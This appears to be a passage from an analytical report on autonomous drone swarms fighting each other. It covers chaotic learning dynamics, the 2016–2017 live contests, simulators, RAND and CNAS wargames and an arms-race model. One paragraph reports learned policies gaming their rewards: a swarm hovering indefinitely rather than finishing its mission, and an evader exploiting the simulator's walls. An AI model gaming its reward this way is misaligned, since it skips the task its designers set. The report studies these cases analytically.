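The cycle from A to C to B is at least regular. Learning can also be chaotic, with a tiny difference at the start leading to quite different tactics later. One common model of learning has each player use a tactic more often when it scores above that player's average:

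rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is how often the player uses tactic *i*, *s*ᵢ is that tactic's score against the opponent's current mixture, and *s̄* is the player's average score. If the opponent uses A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, C scores 0.2, A scores 0.1 and B scores −0.3, so the player shifts toward C. The opponent is adjusting too, which changes all three scores.

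*Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) showed that two players who learn in this way can behave chaotically in a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. When one player's gain always equals the other's loss, their learning can be simple or chaotic, depending on their starting mixtures. When gains and losses do not cancel out, the chaos is temporary. The players in this model never forget a result. *Coupled Replicator Equations* extends the model to players whose memories fade, and finds that their behaviour can show repeating cycles, chaos or irregular bursts between calmer periods.

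Chaos of this kind leaves the average result predictable. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that the players in the 2002 game keep returning almost to where they started, and that over time each earns what perfect play would have earned. The paper also describes a game in which many agents share an interest in using common resources well, and in that game chaos also makes the average result worse. Two enemies' interests are mostly opposed, but they may both want to avoid a wider war, and in that respect the second game could be the closer comparison.

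*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2013) examined games with many possible moves and randomly drawn payoffs. Players kept a running score for each move and favoured the moves with higher scores. If they forgot old results quickly and their interests were strongly opposed, they settled into a single stable pattern. If they had long memories and less strongly opposed interests, their play could cycle or become chaotic. Long memories and shared interests led to many possible stable patterns. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that as the number of players grows, learning settles under a range of conditions that shrinks toward nothing.

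A battle meets some of these conditions. Two swarms have a great many possible moves, and their interests are opposed, though usually not completely. The number of players depends on the design. If every drone on a side shares one policy, as in the work of Jeloka and colleagues, there are only two learners. If every drone learned separately, there would be many, but they would differ from the players in random games because teammates share a goal.

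The biggest difference is that the players in these models keep learning as they repeat the same game, while a swarm that finishes training before takeoff uses a fixed policy in the air. The results therefore do not show that a single battle between such swarms would be chaotic. They apply better to a long war in which both sides retrain after every battle. Even with a perfect record of last month's tactics, an analyst might be unable to predict which ones the enemy would use next month. The models also leave out how payoffs would change as new weapons arrived.

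Training can give unpredictable results even when only one side learns. Jiang trained one version of the blue swarm against a scripted enemy in two sets of five runs. It succeeded 35 percent of the time in the first set and 71 percent in the second, although only the random numbers used in training differed. An engineer could not have predicted how good the next policy would be, but could find out by testing it after training.

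### Tactics that a human would never think of

After the 2017 match at Camp Roberts, Don Davis, who headed robotics research at Georgia Tech's research institute, told Georgia Tech that machine learning might find tactics "that a human would never think of". In Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, he said that simulation had often led his team to ideas outside human experience. He gave no example in either place. His colleague Kevin DeMarco, who led the development of the team's simulator, was more cautious, saying that many drones running simple rules can together "look more intelligent than they actually are".

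Most of the reported learned tactics are ones people already know. In one battle run by Jeloka and colleagues, Blue pretended to head for one target and then switched to another. In another battle, Red moved part of its force to reinforce a threatened spot. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), one aircraft draws the enemy's fire while its partner attacks from the side. Zhang and colleagues' drones learned to send the ball straight over the net when the other team expected a pass, a move volleyball players call a dump. Nobody programmed these moves, so they support the claim that machines can find tactics without being shown them.

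*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) offers better support for Davis. It describes a program that learned the online strategy game Generals.io through self-play. When two armies approached each other, the program made sidesteps and feints that the top players had not used. A board-like game with exact rules is very different from a drone battle, but the result shows that self-play can go beyond expert practice.

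The behaviour that surprised designers most came from gaps in their simulations. Gavin and Bronz's evader quickly learned to fly close to the arena walls, where the pursuers would not follow because they avoided leaving the arena. Real airspace has no such walls. Gavin and Bronz then penalised the evader for flying near the walls, and the pursuers learned to push it toward the penalty zone and catch it as it turned back. Jiang's swarm hovered indefinitely at a safe distance from its target because its reward function penalised detection but did not reward finishing the mission.

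Testing exposed both problems before any flight. The main reply to Davis is that engineers who have run a policy thousands of times have already seen its tactics, however strange, so those tactics can surprise only the enemy. Engineers can also limit what the policy learns. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the learned policy controls only the engagement, and hand-written rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

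How much testing reduces the surprise depends on the opponents used. Thousands of runs against a scripted evader would not have revealed that Gavin and Bronz's pursuers would crash in most encounters with a better evader. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) reports that training against a mixture of learned and hand-written opponents improved results against opponents outside that mixture.

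In the most demanding test, which Jiang used, a new opponent trains only to beat the finished policy. If it succeeds, the engineers have found a weakness they can fix. If it fails, the policy may be sound or the opponent may not have trained long enough, and Jiang thought the latter quite possible. An enemy with more computing power, or with a captured drone to practise on, could search longer for a weakness.

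## Live flights of swarm against swarm

Live flights can reveal interactions between two swarms that nobody thought to model, because real aircraft face failed launches, gusts and crowded radio channels whether or not a programmer has included them in a simulator. Few teams have flown one autonomous swarm against another. The best-documented contests took place at Camp Roberts between November 2016 and April 2017, and all involved a laboratory at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, California.

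### From fifty aircraft to ten against ten

The laboratory began flying the Zephyr, a light foam flying wing, in 2012, with the goal of holding a tournament. Fox News quoted a request for proposals in which the school wanted to buy 100 drones and planned battles of 50 against 50 for 2015. Eight teams would compete over two weeks, and the loser of each match would be eliminated. *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition* (Buettner, 2017) describes each side as fighting for control of the air while defending something valuable on the ground, attacking the other side's, or both. Timothy Chung, who helped set up the laboratory, supervised the thesis in which Gaertner simulated a battle of 50 against 50.

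On 27 August 2015 the school flew 50 aircraft together, but they did not fight. The U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) describes how two groups of 25 followed their leaders and exchanged information by radio. Two people managed all 50 aircraft.

In *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016) explain how two people could control a swarm. With conventional control screens, an operator became overloaded at five or six aircraft. The laboratory therefore had one person monitor the health of every aircraft and the other choose what the swarm did. The second person broadcast a command to the whole swarm, and the planes divided the tasks among themselves. Each plane had an autopilot to keep it flying and a second computer, about as powerful as a smartphone, to decide where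 it should go. Each plane also broadcast its position to the others ten times a second.

We can estimate from these figures how fast a loop between two such swarms might run. A Zephyr cruises at 18 metres per second and moves 1.8 metres between broadcasts. Two Zephyrs flying straight at each other from 500 metres apart would meet in about 14 seconds, which gives an alert supervisor time to call off the attack. From 100 metres apart they would meet in less than three seconds, and the supervisor would probably be too late. However, the planes could not react as quickly as the radio allowed, because in 2016 the second computer steered only by giving the autopilot a new point to fly toward. Chung and colleagues expected aggressive flying to need direct control of speed, turning and climb.

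Preparing the planes took much longer than any dogfight. The laboratory had to prepare four for every three that flew, so a single crew spending 20 minutes on each would have needed over 22 hours to get 50 into the air. The team cut the checks to less than 10 minutes per plane and ran three stations at once. Because a battery lasted only about 50 minutes, it also built an electric launcher that could launch a plane nearly every three seconds.

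After flying 50 planes at once, the laboratory turned to competition. Duane Davis, a researcher there, told the Naval Postgraduate School that the team saw competition as the way to get people to develop better swarm behaviours. On 3 November 2016 the laboratory tested 10 planes against 10 in a form of capture the flag, in which each swarm tries to land planes near the opponent's flag and protects its own by tagging intruders in the air.

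That test came three months before the February contest with Georgia Tech, which both institutions described as the first of its kind. They therefore seem to have called it the first because the two swarms' software came from different institutions. Kevin DeMarco of Georgia Tech described it more narrowly, as the first "intercollegiate" competition between swarms.

### The Arbiter

The planes had no weapons, and in these contests they did not use their own sensors to find the enemy. The school wrote a referee program, the Arbiter, to stand in for both.

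A match under the Arbiter is a repeating cycle. The planes report their positions by radio. The Arbiter computes what each swarm's simulated sensors would have detected and sends the result to that swarm, whose own software selects a response. After the planes move, the Arbiter checks whether any of them could have hit an opponent from its new position. It then updates the score, enforces the rules and displays the state of the match on a screen.

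In the February 2017 flights, according to Defense Daily, the planes tried to get behind their opponents, as in an ordinary dogfight, and an "arbitrator", presumably this program, determined whether an attack had succeeded. A hit therefore depended on position, and no plane had to aim a real weapon at a moving target.

Each plane had to avoid collisions and the ground without help from the Arbiter, and to stay within its own limits when manoeuvring. This was sensible, because a plane that lost contact with the Arbiter would be out of the game but could still avoid hitting the ground.

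The school used both real aircraft and simulated ones running the actual flight software to evaluate ways of pursuing an opposing swarm. It ran the Arbiter as referee in both settings, so a difference between a simulated match and a live one would have to come from something else, such as the wind, the radio or the way the planes flew.

Matches of this kind are good evidence that two swarms can form a closed loop, since a swarm that pursues its opponent must respond to the opponent's moves. They are much weaker evidence about accidents, because Altmann and Sauer's scenario starts with a false sign of attack, such as sun glint, and a swarm that relies on the Arbiter receives a false sign only if someone has programmed one. Airforce Technology reported a more ambitious original plan, in which the 50-against-50 battle would prove software for telling friend from foe, a task in which many deadly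 mistakes occur. In the February 2017 matches, the planes located one another by GPS instead.

The referee also connected the two swarms through a machine that people on the ground could switch off, and war has no such machine.

The replay test for a closed loop would have been fairly easy to run with real aircraft, because the Arbiter could have sent a swarm the recorded movements of an earlier opponent instead of the live opponent's movements. Nobody seems to have tried this.

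### Georgia Tech against the school

The contest on 9 February 2017 was 10 against 8 because two of the twenty Zephyrs had technical problems at launch. The teams flew three sorties.

Before the flights, Georgia Tech's researchers tested their tactics in two stages. They first tried ideas in a simulator that ran 30 times faster than real time, then ran the promising ones in a more detailed simulation on the same computers that the planes carried. DeMarco told the Naval Postgraduate School that on the day of the flights, his team could email new code from the field to colleagues in Georgia, who checked it on powerful computers and sent it back for the planes.

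The teams changed algorithms between sorties to compare them, so the three sorties were more like different contests than repetitions of one. This makes it hard to estimate either swarm's odds of winning from the results.

Accounts also differ on who won. The record of one win, one tie and one loss comes from Raymond Buettner, a professor at the school. But a week after the contest, a Navy official named Ryan Fitzgerald told a conference that the school's swarm had been declared the winner, according to Defense Daily. Both statements could be true if the school scored more points over the three matches. Buettner may also have been polite to his partners, since the researchers took a "politically-correct approach" to naming a winner, according to the school's report. Fitzgerald also said each side had ten planes, and he did not mention the launch failures.

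Neither version helps much in judging whether numbers decide such a fight. If the larger side has about a 79 percent chance of winning, as the random version of Lanchester's law predicts, each side would have won one of the two decided matches about a third of the time. If the sides were evenly matched, that would have happened half the time. Two matches are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and neither team says in its account which side was short of planes.

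The two programs also had more in common than enemy software would. The institutions had worked together on swarms since 2015. Michael Day, on Georgia Tech's team, had worked at the school and was an author of its paper on the 50-plane flight. Kevin Jones, who ran the school's launches, said an important lesson was that outsiders could write behaviours for a swarm as long as they used compatible software. Two hostile states would not share staff or agree on software standards, so their swarms might misread each other in ways these two did not.

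Nobody reported any strange behaviour from the two swarms together. Buettner said that both "executed their behaviors perfectly", meaning that they had produced the data the researchers needed. He added that the analysis was "just beginning". With only three sorties, the researchers would probably have missed anything unusual. An odd interaction that appeared in one sortie out of ten would have a 73 percent chance of not appearing in any of the three.

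Fitzgerald said the school had planned to fly 50 drones on each side but cut the number because bad weather was coming. Jones said there was no significant technical difference between flying swarms of ten and 50 against 50. A much larger contest tested this view two months later.

### The academies' capture the flag

In April 2017 teams from the US military, naval and air force academies flew against each other at Camp Roberts in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chung, who had by then moved to DARPA, was in charge of the contest. According to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017), teams of 11 to 21 students had less than eight months to prepare. DARPA gave them all their hardware, much of their software and some example tactics.

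The teams played in the "Battle Cube", a block of air 500 metres on each side that began 78 metres above the ground. Each team had 20 fixed-wing planes and 20 quadcopters, and could fly up to 25 of them, in any mix, in each of two 30-minute rounds. A team earned points by hitting an opponent's aircraft with a simulated weapon (an "air-to-air tag") or by landing an aircraft on the opponent's flag, a large inflatable target. It also earned points for launching quickly and staying in the air.

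DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) reports that the Naval Academy won the competition by winning both of its matches.

| Date | Teams and aircraft competing | Points | Air-to-air tags | Landings on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Air Force 20, Army 20 | 58–30 | 13–6 | 0–1 |
| 24 April | Navy 20, Army 25 | 70–37 | 16–8 | 5–3 |
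| 25 April | Navy 25, Air Force 25 | 86–81 | 19–18 | 6–4 |

In the second match, Navy's 20 aircraft beat Army's 25 by a wide margin. Navy also had fewer fixed-wing planes, 11 against 17, and quadcopters made only one of that day's 24 air-to-air tags, so neither the number nor the mix of aircraft explains the win. The difference must have come from tactics, launching, luck or the students' decisions, but DARPA's figures do not separate these causes.

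The speed of the ground crews seems to have decided the first match. Army took an early lead, but Air Force got more aircraft up sooner, and DARPA considered that decisive. Day said that a crew could spend no more than about 30 seconds on each aircraft. At that pace, a single crew would need 15 minutes, or half a round, to launch 30. Launch speed seems to have mattered this much even though the academies all had the same types of aircraft, which should have made the algorithms more important. An earlier article in War on the Rocks had suggested that fights between swarms might depend more on the best algorithms than on the best aircraft.

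### How much time the students had

The fighting was also slow. In the final, the two sides made a total of 37 air-to-air tags, or about one every 97 seconds if they flew both rounds in full. With 50 aircraft competing, each aircraft would have made a tag about once every 80 minutes of flying. The true interval was shorter because not every aircraft was in the air the whole time, but it was still far longer than 30 seconds. If each aircraft made a tag every 30 seconds, a small battle could end before a supervisor reacted.

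A single chase could still end in seconds, but the outcome of a match built up over many minutes, and the students used that time. DARPA reports that in the final the large number of aircraft strained the experimental network and made it harder for both teams to send commands and update their tactics. Evidently, people were still trying to change what their swarms did during the match. DARPA attributes their difficulty to the network and does not suggest that they reacted too slowly.

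Sixty aircraft were in the air, with 25 competing on each side and five more per team circling in reserve. Every aircraft that one team launched used radio capacity that the other team needed to control its own swarm. This is probably the most interesting result of all the flights, although the organisers present it as an equipment problem. Neither team could have found the effect by flying alone, and no team had flown more than four aircraft at once before the event. The effect fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. It also reduced the slack in the system, because supervisors cannot stop anything if their commands do not get through.

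The case has limits. DARPA built the network for the event and knew it would carry dozens of aircraft, so the strain may not have surprised its engineers. Two enemies would not share a network, but they would use the same airwaves and each would have good reason to jam the other, so the problem might be worse in war. The strain also counts against Jones's view that moving from 10 aircraft a side to 50 would make no significant technical difference, unless the school's own network would have handled the load better.

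Don Davis told Georgia Tech that his biggest surprise was "how well everything worked". The lead changed four times in the final, and Navy won by only five points, with one more tag and two more landings than Air Force. One or two lucky landings might have changed the winner, but a close contest between evenly matched teams of human pilots would have been just as uncertain.

### Practising in SCRIMMAGE

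The academies developed their tactics partly in SCRIMMAGE, a simulator written by DeMarco's team at Georgia Tech. It can run battles among thousands of aircraft faster than real time, and on a cluster of computers it can run millions of them. Its tests include the real aircraft's control software, so a tactic that works in the simulator needs less rewriting before a live flight.

One tactic developed in SCRIMMAGE and flown in the contest was "Greedy Shooter", in which each aircraft chases the nearest enemy. The aircraft do not coordinate, so several may chase the same target while other enemies fly past. Charles Pippin, also of Georgia Tech, wrote an alternative in which the aircraft negotiate which one takes each target, without a leader.

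DeMarco said that Greedy Shooter had a 50 percent success rate in simulation. This is the only forecast of a tactic's performance in Georgia Tech's account of the contest, and it is hard to interpret because the account doesn't identify the opponent or define success. If success means winning a match, any tactic should succeed about half the time against a copy of itself. A commander would want to know how Greedy Shooter does against Pippin's negotiating aircraft, or against an opponent its designers had never seen.

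Every aircraft in the contest knew where all the others were, which would not be true in combat. Georgia Tech's researchers were using the simulator to find out how much of that knowledge the negotiating aircraft needed before their performance improved. They were also comparing swarm tactics with the old method of fighting in pairs, and found that pairs had advantages over more complicated algorithms even when computers tracked every aircraft. If pairs do nearly as well as a whole swarm, a large battle might break up into many small fights, which should be easier to simulate. DeMarco's team hoped to extend what it learned from two-against-two fights to larger numbers, but some effects, such as the crowded network in the final, appear only when many aircraft fly together.

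### OFFSET and later contests

DARPA's next swarm programme, OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), was much larger, but its swarms appear never to have flown against an opposing swarm. It began in 2017 and held six field experiments. The last took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The programme aimed to let infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones on missions in cities, according to Steinquest's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (2021). The teams that built the swarms worked alongside each other and, at the final experiment, shared their vehicles' position data.

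Recent work on swarm battles at the Naval Postgraduate School, such as that of Clark and colleagues, has relied on simulation.

Most of the military swarm events of 2026 did not involve two swarms fighting either. In June, Australian, American and British soldiers flew swarms over Salisbury Plain in England, where the drones divided up an area and searched it for targets (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The Pentagon planned a demonstration in Florida the same month under its Swarm Forge programme, for which it had chosen 25 companies (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Companies had to fly at least four drones at once and have them find and attack targets with little help from an operator. Other events with similar names are contests between people. Task & Purpose's *No clear winner in military’s first ‘drone crucible’* describes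 one to which the American services sent their best remote pilots.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's requirements for Swarm Forge included "in-field learning", which would let a drone adjust during a mission how confident it must be before it identifies a target. This could make a later battle harder to forecast, because even a thousand simulations before takeoff would have tested settings that the swarm might no longer be using when it met the enemy.

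In September 2026 the arms company Lockheed Martin (2026) described a demonstration at a US Army exercise that came closer to a fight between swarms. A radar detected a group of "red" drones, and the company's software launched defenders that formed a wall in front of them. Whenever the red drones moved, sped up or split into groups, the defenders recalculated their positions and reshaped the wall. The wall held when two defenders temporarily lost their connection. An operator could then switch the defenders to intercepting individual red drones.

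The demonstration shows only that the red drones influenced the blue ones. Lockheed Martin does not say whether the red drones reacted to the wall, and if they were flying a planned route, there was no closed loop. The company is selling the system and gives no figures for how many red drones the wall stopped. The operator still had time to decide when to start intercepting, which was the most serious decision.

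A civilian contest in Berlin in June 2026 seems to meet the definition better. The European missile maker MBDA and a German innovation centre, brigkAIR, organised the Swarm Drone Challenge, which ended with live matches at an air show. In each match, both sides tried to capture the other's boxes while defending their own. *„Capture the Flag“ with UAS swarms* (2026), a report in the German trade magazine Drones, says that 16 teams from 11 nations took part over eight months and that the swarms had to respond to their opponents without direct outside control. The German broadcaster DW reported that AI had written the drones' code and that they flew on their own once a person had switched them on. Flying Algorithms, a team from Abu Dhabi, won, as it had two years earlier.

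The fights took place in a covered cage measuring 10 by 20 by 5 metres, according to ILA Berlin's *The Drone Pavilion 2026*. A drone flying at a modest 5 metres per second would cross the longest side in four seconds. Someone watching from outside would therefore have little chance of correcting a bad move before it took effect, although the cage limited the harm it could do. One competitor told DW that preparation was mostly testing, crashing and repairing the drones.

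A jury judged the teams in the contest on innovation, technical quality and military usefulness as well as on tactics, so the team that fought best would not necessarily have come first. The reports give final placings but no match scores, and they do not describe how the swarms reacted to one another.

### Forecasts set against results

Researchers have compared simulated and real flights for single swarms. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) tested whether one OFFSET team's drones would get in each other's way about as much in simulation as in reality, given the same mix of drones and mission plan. It also reports that operators of that team's system could command real and virtual drones together as if they were the same, but the virtual ones neither suffered from congestion nor caused any for the real ones. Using virtual drones like these to enlarge a live battle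 cheaply would therefore leave out the kind of crowding that strained the network in 2017.

Flights near Bordeaux in France came a little closer to a contest. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), a swarm flew inside a circular arena 50 metres across while a single intruder drone steered toward the swarm's centre. When the swarm moved, the intruder had to change course, which changed the threat to the swarm. The researchers ran the same scenarios in a simulator that used the swarm's real control software and a flight model fitted to real trajectories. The swarm and intruder formed a closed loop that can be studied both in flight and in simulation, but one intruder with a single fixed aim is a much simpler opponent than another swarm.

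No one seems to have published a forecast made before a live match between two swarms and compared it with the score. Georgia Tech's researchers came closest, running many randomised simulations of several dogfighting tactics and also analysing live contests of up to ten against ten. But analysing a flight afterwards is an easier test than forecasting it, because an analyst who knows the result can adjust the simulation until it fits.

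The organisers in 2017 had what they needed to forecast the matches by simulation. DARPA had built a virtual version of the contest for the academies to practise in, and someone with all three teams' final code could have run each match several hundred times the night before. They could have predicted something other than the winner, such as how many tags the quadcopters would make. The three matches produced 80 air-to-air tags and 19 landings, enough for a rough check of such a prediction. The records might not have been good enough to check anything more detailed, because Peltier and colleagues later found few usable engagements in data from a contest between the academies.

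Testing a forecast of the odds of winning would take far more flying. An experimenter would need roughly 150 matches to find out whether the random square law or the duel rule predicts the odds more accurately for ten planes against eight. At three sorties a day, as in February 2017, that would take 50 days of good weather. Both swarms' software would also have to stay the same throughout, and Georgia Tech's team was sending new code back and forth within a single day.

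## Wargames with autonomous forces on both sides

In a wargame, people play governments or commanders, take turns making decisions and deal with the consequences. Researchers can use wargames to study how leaders behave when both sides have autonomous forces, since equations and test flights leave that behavior out. Altmann and Sauer's crisis begins with two swarms already close together and free to shoot, and a wargame can help show whether people would put them in that position.

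A wargame usually can't show how two opposing swarms would interact, because an umpire or a printed table decides what happens when they meet. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. If a table like theirs gives one swarm a 60 percent chance of beating another, that swarm will win about 60 percent of their encounters, however real swarms would behave.

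### RAND's crisis in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports the wargame closest to this subject. In the game, China was the dominant power in a future East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had autonomous weapons and AI. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the team wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

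The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. China only watched as the Americans and Japanese then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy.

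China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then escalated, using submarines, AI and ship-launched drones to keep civilian ships in Japanese ports, and it sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the Americans and Japanese sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

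Those were the first deaths. Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much, but she recalled that once people had died, "it was a different game". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The game stopped there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

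### Speed or misunderstanding?

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. If so, the game supports the fear that a loop running at machine speed would be too fast for its supervisors to control.

But the moves themselves show little sign that speed mattered. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because they could not work out the reason for it, and a slow machine could have given equally baffling advice. Blockades and submarine campaigns also normally last days or weeks, long enough for governments to confer. The first deaths followed a deliberate decision by the United States and Japan, the side that had mostly kept people in charge. None of the moves in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account was a fight between two swarms.

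According to the foundation, RAND's explanation depends on who made the decisions and who was in the line of fire. The United States and Japan mostly let people decide and put machines at risk. This made escalation less likely and mistakes less serious, but it also left them reacting to China's moves. China relied heavily on AI for decisions while exposing its own crews, so its moves were harder to read and its losses harder to accept.

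This is plausible, but a single game can't separate the effect of China's AI from that of its aims. A Chinese team that wanted to dominate the region might have escalated without any AI. The machines' surprising behaviour in the game is also weak evidence of how real machines would behave. Neither China nor the United States had large autonomous forces at the front in 2020, so the people running the game presumably had to imagine what such forces would do. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

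The foundation also sorts autonomous systems by speed, using a RAND chart. It puts missile defences among the fast systems, which leave people little time to take part in decisions. It puts "strategic swarms", meaning masses of drones that could do as much damage as a weapon of mass destruction, among the slower ones. That makes sense while a swarm is on its way to a distant target and its owner can still reconsider, but less so once it meets a fast defence or another swarm, because the slower side may not have time to wait for orders.

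### Are drones a safer target?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published two relevant studies in 2024. For *Swarms over the Strait*, its researchers used a tabletop exercise to devise ways China, Taiwan and the United States might use drones in a war over Taiwan. They represented each side's drones through notional plans for attack and defence. The study has little to do with swarms fighting each other. The researchers expected most future American drones to be remotely piloted or semiautonomous, and the autonomous drones they recommended for attacking Chinese ships needed only "relatively simple autonomy".

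The main conclusion was that China was better placed to use drones in such a war. It already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap ones, while American drones would need long range, which makes them expensive. The researchers also concluded that drones were changing warfare gradually and might revolutionise it only once they shared more information and became more autonomous. They mentioned escalation in a note rather than in their main findings, observing that drones make war cheaper and more tempting but reduce the risk that it will escalate, because they carry no crew.

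The other study focused on the risk of escalation. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, proposed rules to prevent accidents between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. He tested them in an exercise run with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the scenario was a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. An American carrier group came to the aid of the Philippines, and both superpowers deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, because at least their own craft would then be easier to predict.

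CNAS warns that in a full-blown crisis one or both sides might set such rules aside, because uncrewed craft are useful as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Shooting down a drone is more serious than issuing a warning but less serious than killing a crew, so a government can do it without starting a war.

In RAND's game, attacking uncrewed targets did not work as a half-rung on the escalation ladder. China attacked an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft, perhaps thinking this was fairly safe, and the United States and Japan responded by killing a submarine crew. A half-rung works only if both sides agree on how serious the step is, and an island nation under blockade may care a lot about a cargo ship, even one with no crew. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits what happened in the game, since an enemy may hesitate less to attack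 when nobody is aboard.

RAND's players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. The idea is that an enemy will back off if it knows that missiles will fire without waiting for a human order, so the signal works only if the enemy can tell how autonomous the weapons are. According to Shugart, one country could readily check things such as the position, speed and markings of another's drones. It could not readily check whether a drone is flying itself or under remote control, or the conditions under which it would shoot. In a real crisis, a government could therefore give up control over its weapons and gain no deterrence from it.

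A rival might try to find out by provoking a drone and watching how it reacts, which CNAS mentions as a possible way of gathering intelligence. That would help with what Scharre calls behavioral hacking, but the provocation could look like the start of an attack. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. Bracken thinks the alarm when Soviet missile submarines came close to the American coast in April 1978 died down because each side could see that the other's response was limited. Two swarms might miss such restraint unless someone had programmed them to look for it.

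Shugart's biggest worry about rapid escalation is that the side that strikes effectively first in a naval missile war will probably win. If eight ships surprise ten similar ones and sink four, the smaller fleet becomes the larger one within minutes, eight to six. AI might shorten the time for deciding, but fully crewed fleets would also have this reason to shoot first.

### Uncrewed fleets in newer games

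A German project, reported in November 2026, came closer to a swarm-versus-swarm engagement by simulating about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed maritime craft. According to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), the results depended more on how well the craft's capabilities worked together than on the number or quality of the craft. Tactics from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents.

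If coordination matters more than numbers, each side will find it harder to forecast the outcome of a fight. A country can count enemy boats from the air, but it can't easily observe how their software divides tasks among them. The German results cover only which fleet fights better, not whether a government would send its fleet into a crisis.

Human teams played Aquatic Tiger, a two-day wargame about Taiwan that the Atlantic Council reported in March 2026, and a control team decided the results. The American team had long-range underwater drones, which are slow and can't communicate well enough for commanders to keep giving them new tasks. These drones don't fit the idea of tight coupling neatly, because a supervisor might have hours to stop an attack but no way of reaching them.

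### An arms race as a slower loop

Rivals can also escalate over decades, through what they buy. Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, simulated 30 years of competition between two countries, working at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Their starting point was a 1984 computer version of the arms-race equations of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist. In a simple form with two similar countries, these are

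rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *mx* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *kx* − *my* + *g*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' stocks of arms, *k* is how strongly each reacts to the other's stock, *m* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances. If *m* is larger than *k*, both stocks settle at *g*/(*m* − *k*). If *k* is larger, they grow without limit, even if each step takes years.

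The TNO model is much more detailed. Country A starts richer and stronger, while country B's economy grows faster. Each country estimates the other's autonomous forces, with an error of about 25 percent in either direction, and decides how far ahead it wants to be. It then orders new systems, which arrive after a delay and change what the other country sees, so the two countries' decisions form a closed loop.

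Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with different assumptions. They counted it as an arms race when a country's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent within five years, equivalent to about 8.4 percent a year. The winner was the country with the more effective autonomous fleet at the end, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

| Policy | Runs that became races | Races that A won |
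|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Both countries limit autonomy | 29% | 12% |
| A disrupts B's programme | 10% | 87% |
| Each disrupts the other's programme | 0% | – |

Wilmes and van Waas write in their abstract that most runs led to races, but in their results the figure is around 40 percent. This is the share of the combinations they tried, and they warn that some combinations are much less likely than others, so it is not the probability of a real arms race.

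Arms races were more common when both countries reacted quickly. But "quickly" here refers to changing a procurement plan, so leaders would have had plenty of time to step in. The model leaves out diplomacy, so the simulated leaders could not negotiate. It also leaves out war, which makes mutual disruption look better than it should, because countries that disrupted each other's programs might avoid an arms race but end up in a war. The methods of disruption include embargoes on computer chips and luring away scientists, and one of the real-world precedents that Wilmes and van Waas cite is the assassination of an Iranian nuclear scientist.

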